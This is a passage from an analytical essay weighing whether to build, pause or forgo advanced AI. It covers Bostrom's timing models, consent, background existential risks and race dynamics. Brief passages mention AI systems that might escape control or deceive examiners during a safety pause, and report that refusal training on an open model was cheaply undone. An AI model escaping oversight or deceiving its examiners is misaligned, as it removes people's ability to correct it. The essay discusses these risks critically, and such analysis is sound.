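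Finally, governments must spend enough on safety as their countries get richer. In the model, humanity can survive in the long run only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer. One participant in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early draft, objected that fear of being conquered can drive spending on war and dangerous technology no matter how rich countries become. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) suggests that nobody may take the necessary precautions if advanced AI runs the economy and its values become fixed before anyone realises that rising consumption increases the risk of extinction.

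Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept much of this. They write that their conclusion is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, and that it could fail if policy is bad enough. In a revised version (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), they conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This is a good argument against halting all technological progress, but it has little bearing on whether to give up one technology that might itself cause extinction.

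### Is lasting stagnation as bad as extinction?

Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as one of four classes of existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. He defines it as a future in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. At maturity, productivity and control over nature would be close to the greatest that could feasibly be achieved. Permanent stagnation includes a collapse without recovery, an endless cycle of collapses, and a plateau somewhat above the present level. He considers these outcomes "of comparable seriousness" to extinction because humanity would still miss out on most of what it could have achieved.

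This definition covers more than economic stagnation. Bostrom expects a mature civilisation to be able to create superintelligent minds, so a world that gave up advanced AI for good would probably never count as mature, however healthy and prosperous it became. On this view, Forgo would be an existential catastrophe even in the Safe state, where it scores 50 in the worked table.

The comparison between stagnation and extinction depends on counting trillions of future lives. Bostrom makes the simplifying assumption that the value of lives adds up and does not depend on when people live. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years would live 10^18 years in total, whereas he estimates that the accessible universe could support at least 10^34 years of life. If the larger figure scores 100, the smaller one scores a hundred-trillionth of a point. Someone who cares more about the people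 alive now, or who doubts that a good future requires settling other galaxies, would score a lasting human civilisation on Earth far higher.

But even on Bostrom's assumptions, a hundred-trillionth of a point is more than 0, so Forgo is still the maximin choice. Calling stagnation an existential catastrophe can greatly change the expected value of stopping AI without changing which option maximin recommends.

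Another important difference is that people can recover from stagnation but not from extinction. Bostrom's category of permanent stagnation excludes recovery by definition, but nobody living through it could know that it was permanent. People would still have children, argue about politics and occasionally invent things, and any generation might find a way out.

The table below gives illustrative values for Decline on the worked table's scale, where a world that holds up without AI scores 50.

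| World without advanced AI | Value of Decline |
|---|---|
| Growth stops for two centuries, then resumes | 45 |
| Growth almost stops, but billions live at or above today's standards | 30 |
| The population dwindles over many centuries | 10 |
| Existing technology causes extinction after a few centuries | 5 |

Forgo is the maximin choice in every row. The last row scores above 0 because humanity would survive for several centuries before going extinct, and most people would prefer that to extinction within their own lifetimes. The original score of 10 therefore looks pessimistic for stagnation alone, and 20 to 40 seems more reasonable if the population eventually stabilises.

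Maximin's verdict would change only if Decline scored 0 or less. Someone who cares only about whether humanity has a very long future might give 0 to a plateau that ends in extinction, because a few extra centuries would hardly matter to them. For everyone else, Decline would score as low as 0 only if a disaster struck about as soon as an AI catastrophe would.

Bostrom rejects maximin because nobody can rule out that a physical process from a distant galaxy could destroy the Earth at any moment. He jokes that maximin would therefore imply that everyone should start partying.

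## How much risk would people alive today accept to live longer?

Bostrom's case against stagnation counted trillions of people who do not exist yet, but *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only what people alive today stand to gain or lose. Philosophers call this narrower approach a person-affecting view. An impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on what we do.

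On a person-affecting view, doing without AI looks much less safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within a few decades unless medicine changes radically. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. (He uses "superintelligence" loosely, for the most capable kind of advanced AI.) He compares building it to risky heart surgery that may kill the patient but is the only hope against an otherwise fatal disease, whereas some critics compare it to Russian roulette.

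### Forty years or 1,400

Worldwide life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom assumes the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. At that rate, people would live roughly another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

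Let x be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everybody at once. Life expectancy is then (1 − x) × 1,400 years with a launch and 40 years without one, so launching raises it if

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 per cent.

More generally, the threshold is 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀), where m is the annual death rate, q is the quality of life, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after a successful launch. If life also became twice as good, the threshold would be 98.6 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, the threshold would fall to 33 per cent, or to 67 per cent if quality of life also doubled.

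The acceptable risk is so high because success with AI would add so many years of life. On the worked table's scale, where extinction is 0 and success with AI is 100, 40 years of life would score about 3 rather than the illustrative 50 that Forgo gets in the Safe state.

The argument also requires nearly everyone to get the longer life. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, an online forum, a commenter asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got to live 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four hours, and the acceptable risk would be roughly one in 80,000.

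### How long to wait

People need not choose between launching now and never launching, because safety research might reduce the danger in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate s, while people go on dying at the rate m₀. The delay that maximises life expectancy is

t* = (1/s) × ln[p₀(m₀ + s)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number.

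Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting makes the launch about two percentage points safer. But each person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during that year, and they lose a long life only in the 80 per cent of cases where the launch would have succeeded, so the expected loss is also about two points. Waiting is therefore hardly worthwhile, and the best delay is eight months. Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and falls at a moderate rate. If it falls quickly, a short delay removes most of it, and if it barely falls, waiting achieves little.

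Bostrom then adds three assumptions, one after another. The table below gives the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when the risk falls by 10 per cent a year. The second column gives the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching. Bostrom states only the 97 per cent figure, but the others follow from his formulas.

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Best delay at 20% starting risk | At 50% | At 80% |
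|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Plus a 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Plus doubled quality of life | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Plus diminishing value of extra years | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting makes the biggest difference to the threshold. At 3 per cent a year, a year of life counts for half as much if it comes 23 years later. The expected 1,400 years shrink to the equivalent of 33 and the 40 years to 18, so the longer life is worth less than twice what people already have. The 97 per cent threshold therefore does not apply to someone who cares much more about the next few decades than about the year 3000.

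The last row assumes that ten extra years matter more to a person with 30 left than to one with 1,390. Bostrom makes the value of a lifespan proportional to its length (after discounting and adjusting for quality) raised to the power 1 − γ. He sets γ at 0.26, a typical figure from studies in health economics. He remarks that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. A person with a γ of 0.26 would refuse that gamble too, but would accept it if the chance of death were 40 per cent or less. Most people would surely refuse a 40 per cent chance as well, so 0.26 probably understates their caution about risking their lives.

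Bostrom concludes that these adjustments do not change the overall picture. This is fair for the delays in the table, which change by only a few years. But if safety work cuts the risk by 1 per cent a year, starting from 50 per cent, the best delay goes from zero to 29 years with discounting, back to zero with doubled quality, and then to 4.4 years with diminishing value.

Under all three assumptions, if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch comes when the chance of extinction is still 18 to 21 per cent for each of the starting risks in the table. If safety work halves the risk every year, the chance of extinction at the best launch time is about 4 per cent.

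A more elaborate model separates the years before developers can build superintelligence from any pause between building and deploying it. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly. In one scenario, superintelligence is five years away and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70 per cent for about four months, then 25 per cent for a year, and more slowly after that. If the starting risk is 20 per cent and nobody can change the arrival date, the best pause is about nine months. If people could speed up development, they should build the system at once and pause for 1.3 years, which would mean deploying it 3.7 years before it would otherwise have existed.

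His motto for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It amounts to choosing Build now and Pause later, and it depends on the burst of safety progress, for which the figures are assumptions. If a dangerous system could escape or deceive its examiners while they studied it, the pause would come too late. (Bostrom also models a version with safety tests, in which people launch or keep waiting according to the results.)

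### The old, the sick and the poor

People would disagree about the best date even if they agreed about the risks. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. Putting different life expectancies into Bostrom's simplest formula gives a best delay of about four months for somebody expected to live another 10 years, and about 14 years for somebody expected to live another 70.

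Bostrom argues that the best time to launch comes sooner if we give priority to the worse off, as many theories of social welfare do. People who are poor or miserable have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and the old and the sick cannot wait for better odds. Although poor countries have younger populations, he notes that their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

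Bostrom considers the view that about 70 years make a full life, so dying earlier is a misfortune but living longer adds little. On that view, the young could lose a great deal from an early launch and the old could gain little, so the best wait would be much longer. Bostrom thinks the view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

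That is good evidence that old people value their lives, but the argument from priority is weaker than he suggests. In that argument, the worse off are the people with worse prospects without superintelligence. If we judge instead by how lives actually turn out, the worst-off people in any of these futures include the small children who die in a failed launch, and giving them priority is a reason to wait for a lower risk.

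### Applying the cautious rules

The calculations below apply Buchak's rule to Bostrom's figures. Bostrom himself applies neither that rule nor maximin to them. The calculations use the simplest model, measure utility in years of life, and treat the 40 years without superintelligence as certain. With the risk function r(p) = p², a launch that succeeds with probability 1 − x is worth (1 − x)² × 1,400. Launching is better than not launching if x is below about 83 per cent, compared with 97 per cent under ordinary expected utility. With the 3 per cent discount rate, the same risk function lowers the threshold from 44 to 25 per cent.

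The 40 years are not certain, but accounting for that doesn't change the threshold. With constant death rates, this risk function halves the value of an uncertain lifespan, so the 40 years count as 20 and the 1,400 as 700, and the ratio between them stays the same.

Maximin's result, however, depends on the 40 years being certain. If Forgo guarantees 40 years and a launch could kill everyone immediately, maximin rejects the launch, no matter how small the risk or how long people would live if it succeeded. Minimax regret picks the launch, because people would lose 40 years if it failed but 1,360 if they gave up a launch that would have succeeded.

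The 40 years is an average over people who will die next week and people who will live to 100, so no individual is guaranteed it. On any given day, a randomly chosen person has a roughly one in 50,000 chance of dying. The worst outcome for each person is therefore immediate death whether or not anybody launches superintelligence, so maximin ranks the two options equally. The same was true for Harsanyi's New Yorker once we dropped the assumption that only a plane crash could kill a person soon.

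For humanity as a whole, the guarantee is much closer to the truth. Ordinary deaths average out over eight billion people, so Forgo yields about 40 years per person unless another global catastrophe intervenes. If the outcome is everyone's average lifespan, maximin still rejects the launch. The surgery analogy hides this difference because a failed operation kills only one patient.

### Did the patient agree to the operation?

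In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom does not mention consent. Häggström had argued in 2025 that developers should not risk everyone's life without informed consent. He accepts that requiring consent from everyone on Earth would amount to a ban, so he asks for agreement from a solid majority of the world's population.

Häggström also doubts that people want what the model assumes they want. If people were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, he thinks most would dismiss the question as absurd rather than answer 95, 20 or even 1 per cent. He offers no survey, but the guess is believable. An advocate of the model could reply that people are confused about their own interests. Häggström calls that paternalism, which he rejects when the prospect of a longer life comes with a 95 per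 cent chance that everyone dies.

On LessWrong, Bostrom answered a commenter who made a similar complaint about *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that a patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery but can still use an analysis of the trade-offs, and that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. This is a reasonable defence of the calculation but not of the surgery analogy, because a launch would affect everyone at once, including people who had refused.

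Consent is also a problem for those who want to stop. A permanent ban would apply to dying people who would gladly take the risk, and a majority can't consent on their behalf either. Häggström's requirement treats not building as the default, much as a surgeon needs permission to operate but not to leave a patient alone. Whether this is fair depends partly on whether delaying a cure harms people or merely withholds a benefit, a distinction that affects whom we blame but probably matters much less to the patients. One commenter on LessWrong argued that blocking a cancer cure harms the patients who die waiting for it, while another called the delay a forgone benefit.

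### A deal that kills 97 per cent of people

Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. A LessWrong commenter applied this to an offer to kill 97 per cent of people now and let the other 3 per cent live another 1,400 years. In the simplest model, the offer is as good as a gamble with a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and a 3 per cent chance that everyone gets the 1,400 years. Most people would find the offer monstrous, but the commenter argued that the gamble is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because the 3 per cent who survive under the offer could have children.

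Bostrom replied that the model shows only that life expectancy rises at risks up to 97 per cent, not that a risk that high is acceptable. He added that killing people may differ morally from letting technology progress, even if the numbers match, and that a lottery gives people equal chances but very unequal lives. The commenter answered that the timing models also lead to launching at high risk. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the launch date in the simplest model comes when the risk is still 32 per cent.

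Bostrom's reply makes clear that he does not recommend the deal, and the distinction between killing and letting technology progress is important. But the example shows that life expectancy alone is not enough to decide whether a risk is worth taking, because two outcomes can have the same life expectancy even when most people would judge them very differently.

### Counting people who do not exist yet

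The case for a ten-year delay depends on whether we count only people alive today or future people too. At Bostrom's assumed death rate, about 22 per cent of people now alive would die during the delay and miss their chance of a much longer life. If we also count everyone who might live over the next billion years, ten years is one hundred-millionth of that time, and any reduction in extinction risk larger than that would justify the wait. Bostrom made this point in 2003, arguing that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made humanity safer.

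Counting future people therefore favours Pause over Build, as long as the pause makes AI safer. Whether it favours Forgo is less clear, because Bostrom thinks most possible future lives depend on technology that a world without advanced AI might never develop.

The best delay can be much longer if people care even a little about later generations. Another LessWrong commenter recalculated the simplest timing model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay grew from eight months to 11 years, and life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to about 1,008.

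How much people do care is in dispute. One critic on the forum suggested asking politicians about a world where everyone becomes infertile but otherwise lives happily until death. He thought they would call it a catastrophe, although there is little wrong with it if only the welfare of existing people counts. He also objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on slim hopes of immortality. If ten generations in a row had each taken a 20 per cent risk of extinction, humanity would have had about an 11 per cent chance of surviving them all.

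Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on the distant future, and often leave later generations with large debts. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked directly, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Bostrom also said he would defend the person-affecting view only as one component of a more plausible view, not as the correct one. The paper denies that its analysis supports any particular policy. Häggström sees such caveats as a way to avoid responsibility for a reckless conclusion. The paper states them clearly enough, but a reader who remembers only the surgery analogy could easily miss them.

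### Medicine without superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares instead answer the surgery argument by saying that medicine can advance without superintelligence. They propose a treaty with no end date that bans building it, though Bostrom reads them as favouring superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with help from genetically enhanced researchers.

Better medicine would change the simplest result only slightly. If it raised the average person's remaining years from 40 to 100, the acceptable risk would fall from 97 to 93 per cent. Lowering the acceptable risk to 50 per cent would take 700 remaining years.

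A lower death rate matters much more to the question of when to launch, because fewer people die during a delay. Bostrom suggests that if a breakthrough cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a safer launch, since most people now alive could expect to see it. In one of his scenarios, superintelligence is already available and the risk starts at 80 per cent. If death rates fell at once to the level he expects from superintelligence, the best pause would lengthen from about 6 years to 18, or to 34 with a discount rate of 1.5 per cent.

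A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models the pace of safety research in great detail. The omission matters because his main tables hold the death rate constant until launch. Bostrom replied that progress against ageing has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he considers another reason to pause late rather than early. He agreed that people who were safe individually and collectively should favour a much slower, more cautious pace. Longer lives would provide only individual safety, since a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could still kill people who no longer aged.

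## Do other existential risks make forgoing AI just as dangerous?

A world that gave up advanced AI would still be at risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and anything else that can already destroy it. The risk in any one year may be small, but it accumulates, and over a long enough period it could exceed the one-time risk of building AI. This argument relies on Bostrom's 2014 distinction between risks that grow the longer a situation lasts and risks that come from a single transition.

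A **state risk** lasts as long as a particular condition lasts. Nuclear war is a state risk because it could happen in any year that countries keep nuclear weapons. A **transition risk** comes from making a change, such as launching superintelligence for the first time, and people face it once. If the chance of extinction is h each year, the chance of extinction within n years is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance is about 9.5 per cent over a century. A launch with a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone would then be about as dangerous as 51 years without AI.

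AI brings both kinds of risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer whose current system might escape control in any month it runs, and whose next system might fail in ways nobody has seen before. A developer that slows down still has to take the same steps to reach a given capability, and it runs each system for more months along the way. Building AI could therefore replace one state risk with another, even if the first launch goes well.

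### Estimates for war, disease and natural disasters

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave his own estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe, a broader category than extinction, over the following century.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, gave separate forecasts for extinction. The organisers defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000, and catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Hadshar explains that they rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts because nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's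 views.

The organisers asked about engineered and natural pathogens only in surveys before and after the tournament, and did not ask for reasons, because a written debate about how to kill everyone with a virus might help somebody do it. Seven biorisk experts completed the second survey. Williams warns that they are not a representative sample, partly because the organisers recruited some experts through groups that work on existential risk.

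The table gives Ord's figures and the tournament's medians. "Specialists" means experts on the risk in question.

| | Nuclear weapons | Pathogens | Other natural causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe by 2120 | 0.1% | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.012% | 0.0043% |
| Specialists, extinction by 2100 | 0.55% | 1.01% | – |
| Superforecasters, mass death by 2100 | 4% | 1.8% | 0.05% |
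| Specialists, mass death by 2100 | 8% | – | – |

Superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament thought nuclear weapons about 50 times more likely to kill a tenth of humanity than to wipe it out. The institute reports that participants argued a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere and that nobody would aim at the Arctic tundra or remote Pacific islands. Much of the disagreement was about nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause. Some forecasters thought a war between India and Pakistan could bring on a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that even a global war would.

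The gap is far wider for pathogens, where Ord's figure is 275 times the superforecasters'. Many forecasters questioned why anyone would choose a weapon that cannot be aimed. This is a good reason to expect few states to use one, but it doesn't apply to a group that wants to kill everyone.

The tournament's later results do not show which group's estimates of long-term risk are more reliable. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Superforecasters and specialists had been about equally accurate on these, and forecasters' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much long-term risk they predicted. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters, for example, had given AI only a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

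Newer forecasts mostly concern smaller disasters. In October 2025, the consensus on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was a 7 per cent chance that bioengineering would cause a high-consequence biological event before 2030, though an epidemic among animals or crops would count. A Lancet commission reported in October 2026 that nuclear war and the malicious use of AI could each cause extinction within 75 years, though it considered the probability low. It placed natural pandemics in a less severe group, according to UA.News' *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity*. The commission modelled how many years of healthy life people could lose to each threat.

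None of these figures is an estimate for a world that has given up AI. The tournament's forecasts were meant to be all-things-considered, so they include the effects of whatever AI and policies the forecasters expected. Williams suggests that the specialists' high figure for pathogens might include the risk of an AI releasing one. If so, that part of the figure is a risk of Build and should not count against Forgo.

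### Waiting while the background risk adds up

Suppose a successful launch would end all these background dangers, and safety research makes a launch less risky each year. Let h be the background hazard, meaning the yearly rate of extinction from other causes, and x(t) the chance that a launch in year t ends in extinction. Humanity has to survive the wait and then the launch, so its chance of coming through is

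P(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − x(t)).

Each extra year of waiting costs a proportion h of that chance and raises the probability of a safe launch, 1 − x. Waiting is worthwhile while 1 − x grows by more than h a year in proportional terms, and the best launch date comes when the two rates are equal. Gan credits this condition to Binder (2021) and Bostrom. If x starts at x₀ and falls at a continuous rate s, the best date comes when x has fallen to h/(h + s), after a wait of

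t* = (1/s) × ln[x₀(h + s)/h].

If the launch risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, and the background hazard is 0.1 per cent a year, the best time to launch is after 30 years, when the launch risk is down to 1 per cent. Humanity then has a 96 per cent chance of surviving, compared with 80 per cent if it launches at once. Bostrom's simplest calculation for people alive today used a similar starting risk and rate of improvement but gave a best delay of eight months. His delay is shorter because it weighs the launch risk against people's ordinary risk of death while they wait, which he set at 2.5 per cent a year, far higher than the background hazard to humanity as a whole.

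The next table keeps the same starting risk and rate of improvement, both invented, and changes the background hazard. The specialists' row covers only nuclear weapons and pathogens, and Ord's row covers every risk in his total except AI.

| Source of the background hazard | Hazard per year | Launch risk at the best date | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0012% | 0.01% | 75 years |
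| Specialists | 0.02% | 0.2% | 46 years |
| Ord | 0.07% | 0.7% | 34 years |
| Illustrative high figure | 1% | 9% | 8 years |

So if other existential risks are the reason for building AI, then on these assumptions, published estimates of those risks support waiting decades. A government that fears its own destruction more than humanity's might use a figure like the one in the last row, and would then accept a launch far more dangerous than the rest of the world should want.

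The speed of safety research matters as much as the background hazard, but Gan points out that nobody has measured how much such research reduces the danger. His scenario takes its figures from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, a developer that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the danger every 2.9 months. At that rate, with a background hazard of 0.1 per cent, the best wait would be just over two years. If safety improved by only 1 per cent a year, the best wait would be 79 years, and the launch would still carry a 9 per cent risk.

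In this model, giving up AI for good is never the best choice, however dangerous AI is, because a constant background hazard would eventually cause extinction anyway. But there is little reason to assume that the hazard will stay constant for thousands of years. If it started at 0.1 per cent a year and halved every century, the total risk over all future time would be about 13 per cent, and never launching would be safer than any launch with a risk above that.

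The model also assumes that successful AI removes every other danger. Suppose instead that it changes the yearly hazard from h₀ to h₁. Humanity can expect to last 1/h₀ years without AI and (1 − x)/h₁ years with it, so building AI now, rather than never, lengthens its expected future only if

x < 1 − h₁/h₀.

This is Bostrom's formula for individual lifespans, with extinction in place of death. By this measure, a launch risk of up to 50 per cent is acceptable if AI halves the background hazard, and up to 10 per cent if AI cuts it by a tenth. If AI raises the hazard, even a perfectly safe launch shortens humanity's expected future.

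### The vulnerable world

Bostrom's **vulnerable world hypothesis**, from a 2019 paper, is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless society changes greatly. He calls society's present state the semi-anarchic default condition. States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something terrible, no global body can reliably make countries cooperate when their security is at stake, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer badly for it.

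Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in today's dollars, but nobody in the 1930s could have known that a bomb would be so difficult to build. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) describes an imaginary planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium grains. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire. Once they learn enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a hot spark, any one of them can set the surface alight, because burning magnesium draws more oxygen out of the carbon dioxide. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but the example illustrates how a civilisation could be in great danger without suspecting it.

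The hypothesis can support either forgoing AI or continuing to develop it. If ordinary science will find such a "recipe for ruin", as Nielsen calls it, giving up AI only postpones the discovery, and humanity might want powerful AI to help defend against it. But AI could also find the recipe centuries early, or find one that people would never have found.

Nielsen makes the second argument in a later talk. He thinks the basic danger of superintelligence is the power it would give to whoever uses it, and that most discussion misses this by focusing on whether it would escape human control. The knowledge of biology that lets a system cure diseases also lets it design them. Developers can train the system to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can undo that training. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars was enough to make an openly available model much more helpful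 for producing pandemic agents. Some people would use such help. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to bring about an apocalypse in the 1990s and, according to one historian, had enough sarin to kill more than four million people.

Two studies quantify a mild version of this. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent if, among other things, AI enabled another 10 per cent of science and engineering undergraduates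 to make a virus as complex as influenza. These epidemics would be terrible but far less severe than extinction, and neither study shows that the risk of extinction would also rise five- or sixfold.

Nielsen thinks the best reply to his argument is that humanity would cope as it usually has, by controlling laboratory equipment, screening orders for viral sequences and using the police, with superintelligence to help. He accepts that this would work for a while, but doubts that institutions could keep up with AI for long, and notes that some simple weapons are very hard to defend against. One reader of the talk suggested training AI not to develop technologies that institutions cannot handle. That might work if only a few careful developers had such systems, but Nielsen worries that many people will have them.

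Bostrom's remedies are policing thorough enough to catch anyone preparing an act of mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate. A world that enforced Forgo would probably have both, so it might be much better at preventing nuclear and biological attacks than the world of 2022 that the forecasters had in mind. Its background hazard could therefore be lower than in any row of the table. It would also have alarming powers of surveillance, which could themselves be a danger.

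### Are the worst cases equal?

As with the asteroid, maximin ranks Build and Forgo equally if extinction is possible without AI. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that only 10 of 161 forecasters in the tournament gave extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 a probability of exactly zero. For the other 151, the two options have the same worst outcome.

A nuclear war could end humanity next year whether developers continue or stop building frontier AI, so the worst outcomes of the two choices would be equally bad even if AI did nothing to prevent wars. That equality is therefore not a reason to favour AI.

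A shared worst case also does not make the two options equally dangerous. The superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, about four times their total for the causes in the first table. At their rates, those other causes would take about 330 years to add up to the same risk. On the specialists' figures or Ord's, it would take about 150 years. These comparisons probably understate the relative danger of Build, since the estimates for AI include the chance that nobody builds it in time.

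Expected utility reflects these differences. If we allow for extinction from other causes, the illustrative value of 50 for Forgo in the Safe state falls to an average of 49.95 using the superforecasters' figures and 46.7 using Ord's. Maximin gives a tie in both cases.

### What would show that AI reduces the other risks?

The most direct evidence would be forecasts by the same people of nuclear and biological extinction under Build and under Forgo. Williams recommends asking for forecasts conditional on different policies, but the tournament did not ask for them. For biological risk, a persuasive result would be that the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic is below the 0.3 per cent baseline when attackers and defenders both have advanced AI. Evidence that AI speeds up vaccine design would not be enough, because the same systems might speed up virus design more.

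Nuclear war is harder for AI to prevent, because the main causes are political. In a United Nations survey of about 1,300 people in government, business, universities and other bodies, respondents thought international institutions were better at detecting risks and issuing warnings than at reducing them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war*. If they are right, AI that improved early warning would mostly help institutions with what they already do best. AI that helped rivals verify arms reductions they had previously refused to make would be stronger evidence that it could lower the risk. Even complete protection from natural disasters would matter little this century, since the superforecasters put the risk at only 0.0043 per cent.

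Reductions in other existential risks count against Forgo only if they require advanced AI, because the narrower systems that Forgo permits could also screen DNA orders, spot outbreaks or track asteroids.

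## What if rival developers carry on?

Forgo means that every developer gives up advanced AI. No single company or government can choose that; it can only stop its own work and hope that others follow. If a rival carries on, the world still gets advanced AI, along with whatever dangers it brings.

The table below compares building with abstaining alone, assuming a rival builds either way. The numbers are illustrative and on the same scale as the worked table.

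| | Safe | Unsafe | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Abstain alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Abstaining alone scores 80 when the rival's AI turns out well, because many of the benefits would spread but the abstainer would have less say in how people used them. In Unsafe, everybody dies whichever developer builds the fatal system.

Building and abstaining alone both have a worst outcome of 0, so maximin ranks them equally. Maximin favoured Forgo because a world without AI could do no worse than 10, but a developer that stops alone cannot guarantee that minimum. Building is never worse than abstaining alone and is better in two of the three states, so leximin, minimax regret and expected utility all favour it. Maximin still gives a tie if the rival only might carry on, because extinction is still one of the abstainer's possible outcomes.

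### When the race is the danger

This table assumes that the rival takes the same care whether or not it has a competitor, but a developer without one might spend longer on safety. We can allow for this by splitting Unsafe into two states, one in which AI causes extinction whoever builds it and one in which it does so only if developers race.

| | Safe | Unsafe whoever builds | Unsafe only in a race | Decline | Largest regret |
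|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Abstain alone | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 20 |

If AI is unsafe only in a race, abstaining yields 80 because the rival can then build safely, while building yields 0. The largest regret is therefore 80 for building and 20 for abstaining, so abstaining is the only option chosen under minimax regret. The two options still tie under maximin.

Minimax regret recommends abstaining however unlikely it is that racing makes the difference between survival and extinction, but under expected utility the choice depends on that probability. Let p be the chance that AI ends in extinction whoever builds it, and q the chance that it does so only in a race. Building is worth 100(1 − p − q) and abstaining is worth 80(1 − p), so abstaining is better only if q is greater than 0.2(1 − p). If p is 10 per cent, q must be above 18 per cent. If q is only 1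 per cent, building is worth 89 and abstaining 72, but minimax regret still recommends abstaining.

Splitting the state is an improvement, because a developer deciding whether to join a race should consider whether joining makes the race more dangerous. But someone could just as easily add a state in which the rival is careless and the developer making the choice would have built a safe system first. In that state, building yields 100 and abstaining yields 0. The largest regret for abstaining rises to 100 while the largest for building stays at 80, so minimax regret favors building again. A safety-minded company might give this reason for staying in the race. Both states are credible, so the developer needs to judge which is likelier, but minimax regret counts every possible state in full, however unlikely it is.

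### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects safety. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

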